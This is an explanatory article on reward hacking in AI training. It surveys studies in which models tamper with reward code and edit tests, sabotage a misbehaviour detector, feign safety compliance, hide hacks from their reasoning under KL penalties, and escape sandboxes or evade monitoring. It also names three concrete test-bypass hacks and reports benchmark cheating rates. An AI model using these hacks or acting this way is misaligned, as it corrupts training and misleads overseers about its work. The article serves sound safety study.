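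Google now avoids training against its monitors or using their verdicts as a training signal, according to a passage of its report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Instead, it uses their warnings to find and fix weak training environments. Fixing an environment removes the reward for taking a shortcut without penalizing the model for writing about it. Mowshowitz thinks such uses have not noticeably damaged monitoring so far, but he says indirect pressure may be one reason monitoring is becoming harder.

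### Retraining a model that had learned to cheat

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already studied whether training away mild cheating also removes more serious kinds. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a copy of the code that computed its reward.

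A model first trained on tasks it could game went on to rewrite the code that computed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without the earlier training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the first model not to game the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop.

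The retraining corrected the reward only on the tasks it covered. Nobody had rewarded the model for tampering, so there was no faulty reward for tampering to correct. The rate of tampering was low, about 0.14%, and the researchers had built the tasks to encourage cheating. A later study examined whether the same thing could happen in the environments that a laboratory uses for its products.

### Cheating in Anthropic's production environments

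In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. In one version, the hints were in the prompt. In another, the model first learned about the hacks from synthetic documents written to resemble ordinary web text.

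Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, list three hacks that worked in these environments:

- The answer returns an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.
- The program exits with a success code before the tests reach their checks.
- The answer adds a file that changes the test report so that every result reads "passed".

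All three produce invalid records. The model learned to use them, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward. When asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and then gave a harmless-sounding answer. When asked to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. It cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to follow safety rules.

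Misbehaviour of this kind causes a harm that the calculations for the robot with the covered lens don't include. The model produced fewer honest solutions to programming problems and also became less trustworthy in other work. A designer who measured only programming skill would miss the second effect.

The researchers tried several remedies, some of which changed the reward and some of which did not.

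| Remedy | Effect on the wider misbehaviour | Effect on the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the cheating | Reduced it | Depends on the method: a penalty makes detected cheating less profitable |
| Standard safety training from human feedback | Removed it from chat but not from programming | None |
| More varied safety training | Reduced it | None |
| Telling the model that cheating is allowed | Reduced it dramatically | None |
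| Warning the model strictly against cheating | Increased it | None |

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists prevention, varied safety training and permission to cheat as the three remedies that worked. Fox News' *When AI cheats* includes penalties for cheating among the measures that helped, to varying degrees. A penalty works here by keeping the model from learning to cheat, so it has no cheating habit that could spread. In the experiments on small open models, penalties based on realistic detectors often failed to prevent the model from learning to cheat.

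Standard safety training had a different weakness. It rewards good conduct in the situations it covers, and these did not resemble the programming tasks on which the model had learned to cheat. The model behaved well in ordinary conversation afterwards, and would have passed a test made up of conversations. More varied training covered more situations.

### Why permission changed what the model learned

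Inoculation prompting does not change the reward. If a cheat earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, cheating is the best policy for the proxy reward whether the prompt permits or forbids it.

The prompt affects which behaviour training reinforces. When the prompt forbids cheating, a model that cheats is also disobeying an instruction, and training rewards both. A general readiness to break rules would make such answers more likely, so training may strengthen it, and it would then show up in other tasks as lying or sabotage. When the prompt allows cheating, the model can cheat and still follow its instructions, so the same update is less likely to strengthen disobedience. The Decoder presents this as the researchers' theory. It also accounts for the harm done by strict warnings, because a warning adds a rule without removing the reward for cheating, and training then rewards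 the model for breaking that rule.

The method therefore limits how far the damage spreads but does not stop the verifier from accepting programs that don't work. Anthropic uses it in training Claude as a backstop against undetected reward hacks.

### The same experiment on open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, and made a set of difficult programming problems vulnerable to the same three hacks. Passing the tests counted four times as much as using the right format.

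In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most runs. In the other setting, the models learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and only the two Olmo models then used them.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the results of six tests into one score. The highest score in the document setting was 12.8%, for a run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, but almost 11 of those points came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The model in the control, an identical run in which the hacks did not work, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the full score cannot be attributed to the hacks.

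The documents alone may have had an effect. Two of the four models scored significantly higher after exposure to them, before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no increase. The researchers suggest that larger models, or problems whose hacks are harder to memorise, might produce more consistent results. For now, cheating seems to spread to general misbehaviour only under some training conditions.

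Golechha and colleagues also tested KL penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. The penalty usually failed to prevent cheating. At the highest weight, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model cheated while its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the hack and misbehaved more on other tests. The researchers suspect that cheating without openly reasoning about it reflects memorisation, which might spread less to other behaviour. The penalty was not associated with milder misbehaviour in every model. The smaller Olmo model's misbehaviour score was 4.3% at the highest weight and 4.0% with no penalty.

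The KL penalty may be another cause, because it adds up over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a hack requires 10 unusual tokens of code, and discussing it openly requires 200 unusual tokens of reasoning. If each token adds the same amount of divergence from the reference policy, the discussion is penalised 20 times as heavily as the hack. A model that cheats then incurs the smallest penalty by keeping the reasoning that the reference policy would have written and changing only the code. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, while the KL penalty targets divergence from the reference policy, but both could favour leaving a hack out of the reasoning while the hack still earns more reward than it loses in penalties.

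### Environments with known loopholes

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed odd behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes how the model addressed comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that were not supposed to have one. It also added many warnings and caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them higher. Anthropic returned to a version of the model saved three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing.

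The honesty reward failed in the same way as many conduct penalties, because it scored caveats, a visible sign of honesty, instead of honesty itself. Penalising caveats would have discouraged the true and useful ones too. To reward only those, the designer needs to know how certain the model should be about each answer.

By spring, Anthropic was adding training environments faster than its software and staff could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. More than 10% of the environments had problems, including reward hacks, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic corrected the faulty environments before using them again. This corrects the reward itself and does not depend on recognising each cheat during training.

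Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied what such faults do to a model by training an Opus-class version of Claude on 80 real environments where models had already hacked the reward or the researchers judged that they could. The company introduced the study in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), a statement of 31 August about incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

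In simulations, the trained model tried to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. It also attacked internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, altered its own reward function and evaded safety monitoring. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) also reports that neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model inclined to take long series of potentially harmful steps to complete a task, but it did not claim that this was the only cause of the incidents.

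According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", did no worse than ordinary Opus on tests that did not involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. Adding a prompt that said the model would be graded and making a grader clearly visible could overcome both refusals.

Hacker Opus differs from the model in the 2025 study, whose learned cheating led to lies and sabotage more widely. After safety training, that model was more like Hacker Opus, behaving well in conversation but still misbehaving in programming. In both cases, judging a repair by tests unlike the original training is risky. A team that tested Hacker Opus only on ungraded requests could conclude that the faulty rewards had done no harm.

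Faulty reward was also far more concentrated in the 80 environments than it would be in a production model's training. The study is therefore better evidence of what models can learn from loopholes than of how much loopholes affected any released model.

### Cheating rates in current models

Independent tests now measure how often released models cheat. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a public set of benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. It places AI agents in 25 scenarios where they can get a good result without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report these rates:

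| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had rates of at least 10%, while OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, but does not list GPT-6.2 Astra among them. Google's result comes from a much weaker model than Gemini 4 Argon, so it is a poor guide to the company's latest training.

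Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 20 opportunities a day and an independent 4.1% chance of cheating at each, it would cheat at least once on 57% of days. With a 0.8% chance, the figure would be 15%.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different problems. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. Closing one loophole might fix the first model but would do little for the second.

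AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from July 2026, examined how models behaved in cybersecurity tests that required them to find hidden strings of text. A run counted as cheating if the model went beyond the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The difference between these rates and Gray Swan's does not measure progress, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating both changed.

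AISI used a language model to read each run's reasoning and actions, and it describes the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If training makes a model less likely to mention its shortcuts, as in Google's accidental experiment, the measured rate can fall while the true rate rises. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon does this much more often than earlier Gemini models. In one case, its reasoning ruled out hijacking a compiler because that would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. It is unclear how much recognising tests affects Argon's results.

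Even a real fall in the rate of cheating could have several causes. Before releasing Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic had repaired faulty environments, rebuilt its review process and adopted inoculation prompting. New models also differ from old ones in their data, size and skill, and a more capable model has less to gain from cheating on a task it can solve honestly. Any of these changes could lower the rate, with or without a penalty. To measure the effect of one change, a laboratory would have to retrain the same model with only that change left out, then test both versions on the same tasks.
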